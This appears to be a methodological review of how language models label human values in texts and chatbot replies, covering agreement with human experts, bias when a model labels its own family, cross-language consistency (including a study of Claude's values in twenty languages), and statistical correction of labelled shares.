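Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?*, tested ranked choice on material much longer than a post or a chatbot reply. They used English translations of 12 two-hour interviews with people in China about their hopes, anxieties and families. Six experts, including anthropologists and economists, independently chose the most prominent of 58 narrow values, which the researchers mapped to Schwartz's ten. A majority vote gave the three main values for each person. Agreement among the experts was low, with an alpha of 0.389.

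Four open models picked and ranked three values for each interview. The researchers compared each expert with the combined judgement of the other five to estimate how well a person could do. The table gives scores out of 100. F1 ignores the order of the three values, while rank-biased overlap gives more weight to the top of the ranking.

| | Which three values (F1) | Their order (rank-biased overlap) |
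|---|---|---|
| Individual experts | 58.2 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 56.6 | 37.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52.1 | 34.7 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 50.3 | 30.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 24.9 | 17.9 |

Qwen's F1 of 56.6 means it got about 1.7 of the three values right, almost the same as an expert. Picking three of the ten values at random would score 30, so the DeepSeek model did worse than chance. All the models were much worse than the experts at ordering the values. Kostina and colleagues call the experts' score a human ceiling, but a model could exceed it by matching the majority more closely than any one expert does.

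The models and the experts were also often uncertain about different values. The researchers measured how much each model's choices for each value changed when the prompts varied, and this correlated with how much the experts differed at 0.31 to 0.46. Llama and Qwen varied less than the experts did, which the researchers interpret as overconfidence. Consistent labels from a model are therefore not good evidence that experts would agree on them. The study covered only 12 interviews, so the exact figures could easily change.

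Models label values much better when people name them outright. *Comparing Local LLM-Based Extraction of Stakeholder Values for Value Model Visualization* (van der Veek, 2026), a bachelor's thesis, used 20 conversations in which a chatbot asked people to reflect on their values in decisions about public safety. Participants often mentioned privacy or safety explicitly. Two human coders found eight values across the conversations and agreed almost perfectly on which were present in each (kappa 0.92). Three small models agreed with the coders' final list nearly as well (kappa 0.87 to 0.90).

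Ranking was harder here too. For values that at least one side had marked as present, the models' agreement with the coders on rank was 0.54 to 0.57 on weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more. The two coders had reached 0.82 with each other. Both studies label what people said, not what a model said, but chatbot replies seem closer to the interviews because the replies rarely name the values behind their advice.

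### A different labeller, a different profile

*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest test of how much a value profile depends on the labeller. Language models answered dilemmas from four datasets in their own words, and five scoring pipelines assigned Schwartz values to the same answers. One pipeline used ValueLlama. Three used DeBERTa, a small language model trained on labelled arguments, one on extracted statements, one on single sentences and one on the whole answer. The fifth used FULCRA, which predicts scores for all ten values at once.

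| Pipeline | Top three values | Bottom two | Answers with any value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueLlama, extracted statements | Benevolence, security, conformity | Universalism, power | 53% |
| DeBERTa, extracted statements | Universalism, security, conformity | Power, achievement | 96% |
| DeBERTa, sentences | Security, conformity, benevolence | Achievement, tradition | 97% |
| DeBERTa, whole answer | Security, conformity, benevolence | Tradition, achievement | 97% |
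| FULCRA, whole answer | Benevolence, security, self-direction | Stimulation, tradition | 97% |

The first two pipelines extract statements the same way, yet universalism ranks among the bottom two values in one profile and the top three in the other. On individual answers, ValueLlama's top value matched that of the sentence-level DeBERTa only 31% of the time.

Some of this comes from the scoring rule. DeBERTa records whether a value is present, while ValueLlama also lowers a value's score when the answer opposes it. ValueLlama detected self-direction more often than any other value, in 28% of cases, but net support for it was weak, so it ranked fifth in the profile. Benevolence was detected in only 16% of cases, but the answers nearly always supported it, so it ranked first. Counting detections instead of averaging scores would rank self-direction above benevolence, even with the same labels.

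The same model can give different labels when researchers reword the prompt. In the interview study, Qwen's alpha with itself across prompts was 0.55, and the DeepSeek model's was 0.13. Replacing the model with a word list can change the results even more. When Ye and colleagues applied ValueLlama and a value dictionary to 791 blogs written by people, the two methods' scores for the same broad group of values correlated at only 0.04 to 0.09. The dictionary may account for most of the disagreement, since it can count the word "money" towards power whatever the blogger thinks of money.

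Researchers can check for this problem by relabelling a sample with a second model and a reworded prompt. If the profile changes, they need human labels to decide which version is better. In *STONIC*, three people labelled each of 200 answers, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.415 for whether a value was present. This is a rare measurement of how well people agree on Schwartz values in model output, and it is well below Krippendorff's threshold of 0.667. FULCRA matched the majority labels best, with an F1 of 0.81, but the comparison covered only 91 of the answers. DeBERTa with extracted statements scored 0.63 on all 200, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

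*STONIC* ranked the models similarly for consistency whichever pipeline it used, with correlations of at least 0.966 between the rankings. Every version of the ranking also includes the same measure of the models' choices, which would keep the rankings similar even if the labels were poor. Chetvergov and colleagues are therefore right not to treat the similarity as support for the labels.

### Mistakes that models share

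Security is in the top three in all five *STONIC* profiles, but the labelling models may have assigned it too often. In the interview study, all four models assigned security much more often than the experts did. That study used different texts and labellers, and many of the *STONIC* dilemmas involve risk, so security may well be prominent in the answers. Agreement between the pipelines cannot establish this, because models that learned from similar text may have the same bias.

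Suppose two models each answer a yes-or-no question correctly for 80% of texts. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of the texts (0.8² + 0.2²). If they make exactly the same errors, they agree on 100%, although each is still correct for only 80%. High agreement between models can therefore result from shared errors as well as from accuracy.

In van der Veek's thesis, the three models agreed with each other more than any of them agreed with the human coders. This was true both of which values were present, where kappa between models was 0.92 to 0.95, and of ranks, where agreement between models was 0.62 to 0.70. This may be a sign of shared error. However, all three models followed the same prompt, so they may have shared an interpretation of the instructions rather than a bias from training.

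In the interview study, a majority vote among three models raised F1 by 9.5 points over the average single model. Combining models helps only with errors they do not share, so if all three overuse the security label, the vote will keep that error.

Shared errors are harder to notice when models do every step. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* uses models for every step and tests each step separately. For example, three annotators unanimously approved 91% of the names from the model that generates values. But if the model that extracts statements from the text misses a consideration, the later models never receive it, and tests of their steps will not reveal the gap.

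Researchers can check models' labels by having people label a random sample before seeing them, then comparing agreement between models with agreement between models and people for each value. Arora and colleagues show why the breakdown by value matters. Their reviewers confirmed 77% of a model's labels on average but only 38% for "empathy". The reviewers' own choices overlapped more for the empathy examples than for most of the other values, so human inconsistency is not a good explanation for the low figure. The model seems to have applied a looser definition of empathy than people do.

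Such a check can also be reassuring. In the Russian study, when two models had agreed on a label for a text, its two readers rarely agreed on a different one.

### Models that label their own family

Huang and colleagues used Claude to name the values in Claude's conversations, so the labeller and the model being labelled came from the same company and had similar training. A Claude model may describe a cautious reply as "ethical responsibility" where another model or a person would write "overcaution". It may also overlook habits that are normal for Claude.

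Zhang and colleagues used responses from a more varied set of models, but five of the twelve were Claude models, and Claude 4 Opus wrote the rubrics. To compare the models' priorities, the researchers also had Claude 4 Opus name the values that set each model's responses apart, and a program matched these names to the 26 categories in Anthropic's hierarchy. Claude models came out high on "ethical responsibility", while OpenAI's came out high on "efficiency and resource optimization". These differences may be real, but they rest on Claude's descriptions and on categories from Claude's conversations. The prompt for matching responses to the rubric also included each model's name above its response, so a model's reputation could have influenced its score.

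There is evidence that models prefer their own answers, but not that they label them more favourably. In *STONIC*, models chose between an answer they had written earlier and a ready-made one from the dataset. On a scale from −1 (always the ready-made answer) to +1 (always their own), the median was 0.79, and all 17 model configurations with enough usable data preferred their own answers. They may have done so because their own answers were more detailed or better suited to the situation. A stricter test would use another model's free-form answer as the alternative.

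Arora and colleagues' results suggest that a model does not always agree more with labels from its own model family. A small Mistral model labelled chatbot responses using Anthropic's free-naming prompt, and two larger models then checked the labels. Llama-3.3-70B confirmed 81% of them, and the larger Mistral model confirmed 72%. Llama also chose slightly more values per response, which made it more likely to include any given label. The responses came from existing datasets, so the test does not show how Mistral would label its own replies.

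Researchers can test for self-labelling bias by having models from two companies label both companies' replies, with the names hidden and the order shuffled. For example, company A's model might find honesty in 30% of A's replies and 22% of B's, while B's model finds it in 24% and 20%. Both models find honesty more often in A's replies, so part of the difference is probably real. But the gap is eight percentage points with A's model and four with B's, so its size depends on which model does the labelling. People would need to label some of the same replies to show which gap is closer to their own reading.

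### Is the crowd average the right standard?

Researchers often judge a model labeller by how close its scores are to the average of several people's ratings. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested GPT-4o this way on about 4,500 posts written by people, using the ratings from Epstein and colleagues' study. On a scale from 0 to 6, GPT-4o's scores were 0.95 points from the crowd average, while an individual's were 1.07 points from the average of the other raters. GPT-4o did at least as well as individuals on 16 of the 19 values and worse on stimulation, achievement and personal security.

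The comparison slightly favours the model. The model is compared with the average of everyone who rated the post, while each person is compared with the average of the other raters, which is noisier because it includes one fewer rating. With four raters and random errors of equal size, this would make the model's error about 3% smaller than a person's even if the model were no more accurate. The reported difference is 11%, so most of it has another cause.

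A more serious problem arises when readers really disagree. Suppose three people give a post 0 for humility and three give it 6. A model that answers 3 matches the average exactly, even though nobody thought the post was moderately humble. Each person is 3.6 points from the average of the others, so the model looks far better than the people.

Readers' average rating is a sensible standard for estimating how strongly readers as a group see a value across many replies. If the aim is to check whether a reply meets a company's written definition of honesty, trained annotators who apply that definition are a better comparison, because most readers may not know it. Each person's own ratings are the standard for predicting how that person will read a reply, as with the personalised version of GPT-4o in Epstein and colleagues' study.

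When people barely agree with each other, an automatic judge can also agree with them more than they do with each other and still have low agreement. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), people and an automatic judge rated model responses. Kappa, weighted to penalise larger differences more, was 0.10 between two people and 0.21 between the judge and a person, which is higher but still low.

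In a second study from the same project, 51 people rated how strongly model responses expressed particular values, and their ratings correlated at 0.48 with the judge's. For each response, they rated three values a classifier had marked relevant and three it had marked irrelevant. Distinguishing relevant from irrelevant values would by itself produce some correlation, so 0.48 may overstate how well the judge measures the strength of a clearly relevant value.

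Researchers who want to preserve disagreement could have the model predict what share of readers will see a value in a reply. They could then test the prediction on people whose ratings the model has not seen. For the post whose readers split evenly over whether it showed humility, the correct prediction would be half.

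## Whether labels hold across languages and cultures

Comparing a model's values across languages requires each label to mean the same thing in each language. Researchers support such comparisons with several kinds of evidence. Psychologists test whether a value theory's structure recurs when people in different societies answer questionnaires. Annotation projects can test whether people from different cultures label the same text alike. When a language model does the labelling, researchers also have to check that it applies the same standard in every language. These tests are easy to confuse, but passing one does not imply passing another. For example, Schwartz's circle of values might appear in the answers of both Hindi and English speakers, while a model labeller mistakes ordinary Hindi politeness for warmth.

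### What questionnaires allow researchers to compare

Tests of measurement invariance start from a simple model of how a person answers a questionnaire item:

answer = a + b × strength + error

In this model, a person's expected answer to a question is a + b × strength, where strength is how strongly the person holds the value, b is how much the answer rises with each unit of strength, and a is the average answer of someone whose strength is zero. Researchers fit the model to several countries at once and test how much of it can be the same in all of them.

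| Level of invariance | What is the same in every country | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which value | The general structure |
| Metric | Also b | How a value relates to other things, such as age |
| Scalar | Also a | Average scores |

Suppose that people in two countries value tradition equally, but the translated items sound milder in one language, so people there rate each item half a point higher. The items then have the same slope (b) in both countries but different intercepts (a). Researchers could still compare how tradition relates to age, but the average scores would differ by half a point only because of the translation.

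In 2008, Eldad Davidov, Peter Schmidt and Schwartz ran these tests on the European Social Survey's 21 value questions in 20 countries. They found metric invariance but not scalar invariance across all the countries, so researchers could use the survey to study how values relate to other attitudes but could not safely rank all the countries by their average scores. They also had to reduce the ten values to seven by merging three pairs of neighbouring values, such as power and achievement, because people's answers did not separate them.

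Nearly all those countries are European, and critics have asked whether the theory works as well elsewhere. Results from Schwartz's first questionnaire did not fit the circle well in some samples outside the West, including several from sub-Saharan Africa. He and his colleagues suspected that the questionnaire was at fault rather than the theory. They wrote a simpler, less abstract one with short descriptions of people, tried it in places such as South Africa and Uganda, and reported in 2001 that the expected structure largely appeared. Their result supports the theory, but it also means that one way of measuring values can fail in a society where another works. Labelling texts is a different method from either questionnaire, so it might also fail in some societies.

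The moral foundations questionnaires have a weaker record. Much of the early data came from volunteers on a research website, most of them American. In 2019, Burak Doğruyol, Sinan Alper and Onurcan Yilmaz tested a short version of the questionnaire in 30 societies. The five foundations appeared in both Western and non-Western samples, but how strongly the items related to them differed between samples, so the questionnaire reached configural but not metric invariance. Even within the United States, Don Davis and colleagues found in 2016 that the binding foundations were less closely tied to conservatism among Black Americans than among White Americans.

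Mohammad Atari, Haidt, Graham and others responded with a new questionnaire, MFQ-2, published in 2023 in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) They developed it with data from 25 populations and split fairness into equality and proportionality, which makes six foundations. To compare 19 of the populations, they used alignment, a method that allows a and b to differ somewhat between groups and looks for the solution with the fewest large differences. They concluded that the questionnaire works well across cultures. This claim is more modest than full scalar invariance but probably more realistic, since few questionnaires pass the strict test in so many places. They also found that the relationships between the foundations varied across populations.

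### Why this does not carry over to labels

Questionnaire studies test how people's own values relate to their answers to fixed items. Value labelling has no fixed items, and labellers judge text that someone else wrote. Labellers take the place of the questionnaire, so they have to apply the same standard in each language.

In labelling, the labeller's threshold for applying a label corresponds to a in the formula. Labels would have scalar invariance if replies that express a value equally strongly had the same chance of getting the label in both languages. No questionnaire result can establish this, because respondents never see the replies.

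Differences in grammar make it hard to decide whether replies in two languages express a value equally strongly. Korean verb endings mark how politely a speaker addresses the listener, so a chatbot writing Korean has to choose a level of politeness in nearly every sentence. An English reply translated into Korean needs these endings too, although its author never chose to be especially respectful. A labeller who knows Korean well may ignore the usual polite ending and notice only departures from it, while a less experienced one may label every reply as respectful.

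Researchers need to decide what a label such as "warmth" refers to. It could refer to things a reply does, such as praising the user's idea, regardless of what is usual in the language. It could also refer to how warm the reply seems to someone who reads that language every day. If compliments are more common in another language than in English, a reply with two compliments might seem friendly in English but normal in the other language. Both definitions are reasonable, but they can lead to opposite conclusions about which language a chatbot is warmer in.

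### People from different backgrounds

Most multilingual datasets measure agreement only within each language, so their agreement scores don't show whether people from different cultures use a label in the same way. In the nine-language political corpus of Scharfbillig and colleagues, for example, the high alpha for Greek measures how well Greek annotators agreed with each other about Greek texts. It would be just as high if the whole Greek team used "tradition" more broadly than the German team did. All the project's annotators labelled one speech during training. Comparing the teams' labels for that speech would be a start, though a single speech contains few examples of most values. In the Helsinki-led project on parliamentary speeches, annotators also read different speeches in each language.

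When native speakers collect texts written in their own language, the wording is natural, but each language group labels different material. Having every group label translations of the same texts makes the material comparable, but translation may remove the expressions that speakers normally use to convey a value.

Giving people from several countries the same texts in a shared language avoids this problem, although it tests only the labellers' backgrounds. Three raters from Nigeria and three from India gave safety labels to a set of English dialogues that Western raters had already labelled for safety. All seven labels, including the original one, matched for 32.6% of the dialogues. This is not strong evidence of cultural differences, because seven labels rarely all match even without them. For example, with two options, if each of the seven labels independently had an 85% chance of being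 the more common option, all seven would match for about 32% of dialogues (0.85⁷ + 0.15⁷).

A better measure compares agreement within countries with agreement between them. Suppose two Nigerian raters chose the same label 80% of the time. If a Nigerian and an Indian rater agreed 78% of the time, the raters' country would hardly matter, but if they agreed only 60%, it would matter a great deal. The same comparison would work for value labels if every text had at least two raters from each country.

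### Five model labellers in English and Chinese

*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* directly tests model labellers in English and Chinese. It used 847 dilemmas from an English-language Reddit forum and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese benchmark. Language models translated each set into the other language, and five models scored every dilemma from −2 to 2 on each of the six moral foundations in MFQ-2. The labels therefore describe stories about personal conflicts, not a chatbot's replies.

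Two of the researchers, both fluent in English and Chinese, scored 20 of the stories in both languages without seeing the models' scores. They deliberately included many stories that the models had found difficult. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha for the five models on all the stories. For the 20 stories, it shows weighted kappa between the two people and between the people and the models.

| Foundation | Between five models (alpha) | Between two people (kappa) | People and models' median (kappa) |
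|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| Authority | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Proportionality | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Loyalty | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| Equality | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Purity | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.24 |

Only care reached what the researchers call acceptable agreement between the models, and only care is above Krippendorff's lower threshold.

The researchers argue that some foundations are harder to score, because the same three had the highest agreement among both people and models. This is reasonable for the top half of the table, but purity was the hardest foundation for the models, while the two people agreed on it better than on loyalty or equality. For one Chinese story, the people's average purity score and the models' median were at opposite ends of the scale.

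The researchers also report that the models' median was within one point of the people's average in 78% to 93% of cases, depending on the foundation. This measure overstates agreement when most scores are close together. It was highest for equality, at 93%, yet the stories that people scored higher for equality tended to get lower scores from the models (rank correlation −0.27). These figures come from 40 cases chosen partly for their difficulty, so they are rough and probably worse than for typical stories. Even so, they do not support using the models' scores in place of people's for any foundation except perhaps care.

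The models were more consistent across translations than these figures might suggest. Their scores for the original and translated stories correlated at 0.83 or higher, and the average shift between languages was less than 0.025 standard deviations. So the models did not generally score a foundation higher in one language than in the other, at least for this pair. Both languages have a lot of text for models to learn from, and the result may not hold for languages with less. Two of the five labellers, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, also translated the stories, and they may have translated moral language into wording that they would label the same way.

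This check matters because the researchers compare the two languages on the assumption that the labellers' biases cancel out, which happens only if each bias is equally strong in both languages. If the models scored authority half a point too high in both English and Chinese, the difference between the languages would still be correct, but if they did so only in Chinese, it would be off by half a point. The small average shift makes such an error unlikely here.

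The researchers also found that "authority" covered different conflicts in the two sets of stories, a problem that translation checks cannot detect. The Reddit posts were mostly about families, while the Chinese stories were more often about institutions. A daughter who ignores her father's wishes and an employee who reports the boss both challenge authority, but the same person may judge them very differently. The researchers therefore split authority into family and institutional kinds. This improved how well the scores predicted verdicts on the stories by only 0.004, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the difference in meaning is a stronger reason for the split than the gain in accuracy.

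### Claude's values in twenty languages

In July 2026, Anthropic published the largest comparison so far of value labels on a model's replies in different languages. The researchers sampled 309,815 conversations in which users had given Claude a subjective task. The sample covered three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai, with about 5,000 conversations for each combination of model and language. The conversations took place over two weeks in May 2026, according to The Decoder's news report on the study, *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*.

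The researchers took the 3,307 value names that Huang and colleagues had extracted from earlier conversations and manually merged those with similar meanings, which left 339 values. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then marked each value as present or absent in every conversation, making about 105 million yes-or-no decisions in total. Because the names came from English descriptions, a value that is important in another language may be missing from the list.

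Users in different countries ask for different things. If Hindi speakers more often wanted comfort and Russian speakers more often wanted technical criticism, Claude would seem warmer in Hindi even if it responded to the same request in the same way in both languages. To reduce this problem, the researchers also had Claude label each conversation's task, its topic and the values the user expressed, and statistically adjusted the results for all three.

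These controls can only adjust for differences that the labels capture. Conversations with a student looking for a first job and a manager considering a promotion might both count as career advice. Claude also assigned the labels, so if it labelled users' values less reliably in some languages, the adjustment would be less complete in those languages.

The researchers then looked for values that often appeared together. For example, replies labelled "warmth" were often also labelled "encouragement", and less often "accuracy". The researchers used a statistical technique to compress the 339 labels into a few axes based on these patterns. Each value has a weight on each axis, and a conversation's position depends on the weights of the values present in it. On one axis, "encouragement" moves a conversation towards warmth and "accuracy" moves it towards rigor.

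| Axis | Some values at the first end | Some values at the second end | Languages leaning to each end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference vs. caution | Accommodation, respect for preferences | Responsible guidance, harm reduction | Arabic; English |
| Warmth vs. rigor | Positive framing, encouragement | Accuracy, transparency | Hindi and Arabic; English and Russian |
| Depth vs. brevity | Nuance, critical thinking | Brevity, compliance | English; Arabic |
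| Candor vs. execution | Honesty, intellectual humility | Results orientation, optimisation | Dutch; Indonesian |

Claude was warmest in Hindi, followed by Arabic, and leaned most towards rigor in English and Russian. Anthropic describes the Hindi and Arabic replies as having more polite language, humour and affirmation of users' ideas and work. In English and Russian, Claude more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. If a Hindi speaker and a Russian speaker each showed Claude an identical business plan, they might therefore come away with different opinions of how good it is. The warmth vs. rigor and candor vs. execution axes varied most between languages, and the other two were more stable.

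The axis names simplify what the axes contain. "Respect for preferences" contributes to both deference and brevity, and "transparency" to both rigor and candor. On each axis, roughly 250 to 280 of the 339 values contribute less than average, so a few values determine most of a conversation's position. The two ends of an axis are not always opposites. The Decoder reports that more warmth tended to go with less rigor, and more deference with less caution, but that depth and brevity could appear together in a conversation, as could candor and execution. Replies in a language that leans towards brevity may therefore still have depth.

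Together the four axes capture about 15% of the variation that remains after the controls. If that variation were spread evenly over 339 unrelated directions, any four would capture only 1.2%, so the axes describe real patterns in the labels. Still, they don't capture most of the differences between conversations. Two languages with the same position on all four axes could differ in how often Claude mentions family duty or privacy, and comparing their positions would not reveal the difference.

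The differences are also small compared with the variation between conversations. On average, Sonnet 4.6 was 0.14 standard deviations towards deference and Opus 4.7 was 0.24 towards caution. If positions are roughly normally distributed, a random conversation with Opus 4.7 would be further towards caution than a random one with Sonnet 4.6 about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the models did not differ.

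Such small differences are easy to detect in a sample this large. Each language has about 15,500 conversations, so chance error in its average position is only about ±0.016 standard deviations. At that precision, a small labelling bias would also produce a clear and repeatable difference between languages, for example if Sonnet 4.6 marked warmth slightly too readily in Hindi.

This kind of bias affects comparisons between the three Claude models less than comparisons between languages. Each model has the same mix of languages, so if the labeller is too generous with warmth in Hindi, it raises all three models' scores by a similar amount. Anthropic points out that the models' profiles match how users and its own staff describe them, with Sonnet 4.6 seeming warm and Opus 4.7 tending to hedge. The Decoder objects that this is not an independent check, because some of those descriptions are Anthropic's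 own. Even an independent match would support the comparison between models without showing that the labels mean the same in Hindi as in Russian. Sonnet 4.6 was also both the labeller and one of the models being compared, which raises the general problem of a model labelling its own family.

### A change in behaviour or a change in labelling

The Decoder reports that Anthropic tested the labels for language bias using 800 conversations translated into eight languages, and that Anthropic does not rule out some remaining bias. The test's logic is sound because translating a conversation should not change what Claude does in it. If the labels change, either the labeller treats the languages differently or the translation has altered the text. If the labels stay the same, differences between real conversations in those languages are more likely to come from Claude's behaviour.

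Such a test can detect smaller biases when the labels are more consistent and there are more conversations in each language. As a rough guide, if a conversation's positions before and after translation correlate at 0.83, the lowest figure in the English-Chinese study, then 800 conversations in each language would give the average shift a margin of error of about 0.04 standard deviations. With 800 conversations divided among the eight languages, or 100 in each, the margin would be about 0.11. Several of the differences that Anthropic reports between its models are about that size, so a test with 100 conversations per language could miss a bias as large as those differences.

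A more basic problem is that a translated reply may not resemble one that Claude would write in that language. Suppose that Claude's Hindi replies normally contain courteous phrases that its English replies lack, and that Sonnet 4.6 labels these phrases as warmth although Hindi speakers consider them ordinary. A literal translation from English would not contain the phrases, so the labeller would pass the test but still overcount warmth in real Hindi conversations. Anthropic lists polite language as typical of the Hindi and Arabic replies, so this error could plausibly explain its main result. It is less likely to explain the more frequent affirmation of users' work, which a good translation should preserve.

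The translations also cover only eight of the twenty languages, which leaves twelve unchecked. A model labeller can be consistent across one pair of languages but not another, so results for the eight may not hold for the other twelve.

Translating in both directions would give a better test. Researchers could take Claude's English and Hindi replies to similar requests, translate each set into the other language, and label all four sets.

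| Replies labelled as warm | Labelled in English | Labelled in Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Claude wrote them in English | 30% | 36% |
| Claude wrote them in Hindi | 42% | 48% |

The usual comparison, between English replies labelled in English and Hindi replies labelled in Hindi, would show a gap of 18 percentage points. In the full table, replies written in Hindi get the label 12 points more often whichever language the labeller reads, so that part of the gap probably comes from Claude's behaviour. Labelling the same replies in Hindi instead of English adds the other six points, so those come from the labelling or the translation. People who read both languages could check whether the translations added or removed warmth.

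*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* used the same kind of design to study models' verdicts. Nine models decided whether the person telling each story had acted wrongly. The researchers separately varied the language of the story and the language they told the model to reason in. On the Reddit stories, changing the reasoning language moved the share of "wrong" verdicts by an average of 7.2 percentage points, while changing the story language moved it by 3.5. Models were generally more lenient when they reasoned in Chinese.

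A verdict is a yes-or-no answer from the model itself, so a labeller's standard cannot explain the shift. This is good evidence that models can behave differently in different languages, but the effect varied greatly between models. When the language of reasoning changed, verdicts from Ernie, a Chinese model, shifted by more than 20 points, while those from Claude Sonnet 4, a predecessor of the models in Anthropic's study, shifted by less than three. The study tested judgements about blame, which are not closely related to how warmly a chatbot gives advice.

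The researchers conclude that the models became more or less severe without changing their moral priorities, because the foundations ranked similarly by influence on verdicts in all the language conditions (an average rank correlation of 0.88). The conclusion about priorities depends on the labels. A foundation with unreliable scores, such as purity, will seem to have little influence in every condition, which could make the ranking look more stable than the models' priorities are.

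Language also affects how models write about politics, and this effect does not depend on value labels either. Wang (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, had 11 models write about 74,000 passages in 16 languages on 14 social and political topics. The passages argued for a position, argued against it or were meant to be neutral. For each combination of model, language and topic, Wang trained a simple classifier to tell the two sides apart, then used it to measure where the neutral passages fell between them. Language explained about five times as much of the systematic variation in this neutral point as the choice of model did. The models also shifted in similar ways. On average, a model's pattern across languages and topics correlated at 0.61 with the average pattern of the other ten.

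This method avoids a labeller whose threshold differs between languages, but its scale can still vary between them. If the passages in favour of a policy are more extreme in one language than in another, a neutral passage with the same content will appear closer to the opposing side in the first language. The results are therefore stronger evidence that language matters than they are of how far a model's neutral position has moved.

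The verdicts and the political passages make it plausible that part of the difference Anthropic found is a real change in Claude's behaviour, but they cannot show how large that part is for warmth in Hindi. Researchers could find out by asking people who use Hindi and English every day to label a few hundred replies in each language, using definitions that state whether ordinary politeness counts as warmth. If these readers find the same gap as Sonnet 4.6, the labelling is probably not the cause. If they find a much smaller gap, Hindi users may be getting advice that is no warmer, by their own standards, than the advice English users get.

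## What labelling errors do to a value evaluation

Suppose a user asks whether a town should close its mobile library, and a chatbot replies that everyone should be able to borrow books, wherever they live. The reply fits universalism, but a model labeller marks it as benevolence. One such mistake hardly matters among thousands of replies, but frequent ones change the chatbot's measured value profile and the claim that researchers publish about it.

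In the Russian texts that Chetvergov and colleagues studied, benevolence and universalism were equally common, yet benevolence made up about 12.4% of the models' first choices and universalism 5.8%. A researcher who had only the models' labels could report that the writers expressed care for people close to them more than twice as often as concern for everyone, when that difference came entirely from the labelling.

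### Correcting an observed share

Two error rates connect the share of texts that get a label with the share that deserve it. Recall is the fraction of texts expressing a value that get its label. The false positive rate is the fraction of all other texts that get the label anyway. Adding the right and wrong labels gives

observed share = recall × true share + false positive rate × (1 − true share)

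and solving for the true share gives

true share = (observed share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers. Researchers estimate the two error rates from a calibration set, which is a sample that people have also labelled.

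For universalism in the Russian study, recall was 0.475 and the true share was 10%, so the models correctly labelled 4.75% of all texts. Their precision, the fraction of universalism labels that were right, was 0.833. The observed share was therefore 4.75 / 0.833, or about 5.7%. (The 5.8% above is slightly higher because it leaves out unusable answers, which the recall figure counts as misses.) The wrong labels made up the remaining 0.95% of texts. They fell on the 90% of texts that expressed other values, so the false positive rate was 0.95 / 90, or about 1.06%. The formula then recovers the true share:

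(0.057 − 0.0106) / (0.475 − 0.0106) ≈ 0.10

The same labeller can also overstate a value. The table keeps both error rates fixed and changes only how common universalism is.

| True share | Observed share | Labels that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 4% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 31% |
| 2% | 2.0% | 48% |
| 10% | 5.7% | 83% |
| 30% | 15.0% | 95% |

When the true share of universalism is about 2%, the missed texts and the false positives cancel out. The labeller overestimates the share when it is lower than that and underestimates it when it is higher. A precision of 0.833 on a balanced test set is therefore a poor guide to precision on real conversations, where most values are rare.

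A low count is also hard to interpret because the judge may have missed many cases. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a model judge that found only about a fifth of the kinds of defect in automated transaction agents. The study adds that any rate above zero from such a judge is an undercount, but that is true only if false positives are very rare. In the first row of the table, false positives make the observed share eleven times the true one.

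### A difference that does not exist

Suppose a chatbot expresses universalism in exactly 10% of its replies in two languages, but the labeller recognises it better in one of them.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| True share | 10% | 10% |
| Recall | 0.475 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate | 1.06% | 1.06% |
| Observed share | 5.7% | 9.0% |

In the evaluation, the chatbot would appear to express universalism more than one and a half times as often in language B as in language A. Collecting more replies would make the researchers more certain of this false gap of 3.3 percentage points, because the margin of error would shrink from about 2.3 points with 1,000 replies per language to about 0.2 with 100,000.

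When the error rates are the same in both groups, labelling errors shrink real differences instead of inventing them. If the true shares are 10% and 20% and recall is 0.475 for both, the observed shares are 5.7% and 10.3%. The general rule is

observed difference = (recall − false positive rate) × true difference

so this labeller would report less than half of any real gap, though in the right direction. With unequal recall, even the direction can be wrong. If the true share were 15% in language A and 10% in language B, the observed shares would be 8.0% and 9.0%.

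Recall can also differ between two chatbots that write in the same language. A chatbot that explains its reasons gives the labeller more evidence of its values than one that offers the same advice without explanation. Wu and Piper suggest that models may signal common values more explicitly than people do, and one model may do so more than another.

The false positive rate can change too, because it depends on what else is in the texts. For example, a labeller might mark 29.5% of universalism replies as benevolence. If universalism then rises from 10% to 30% of replies, replacing values that the labeller rarely confuses with benevolence, the change adds almost six percentage points to the measured share of benevolence. Researchers can allow for this by correcting all the values together with a full confusion table, which records how often replies expressing each value get each label.

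### How much a correction can fix

The accuracy of the correction depends on the calibration set. Suppose a model labels a very large set of replies with the universalism error rates above, and people label a random 500 of them. About 50 of the 500 would express universalism, so recall would be estimated from only those 50.

| Method of estimating the 10% share | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Correction formula | ±3.5 points |
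| People's labels alone | ±2.6 points |
| PPI++ | ±2.1 points |

Here the correction formula does worse than ignoring the model's labels and counting only the human ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction becomes unstable when recall is close to the false positive rate, because the formula divides by the difference between them. PPI++, which the paper also describes, starts from the share of calibration items that people gave the label, then adjusts it according to whether the model applies the label more or less often in the full set than in the calibration set.

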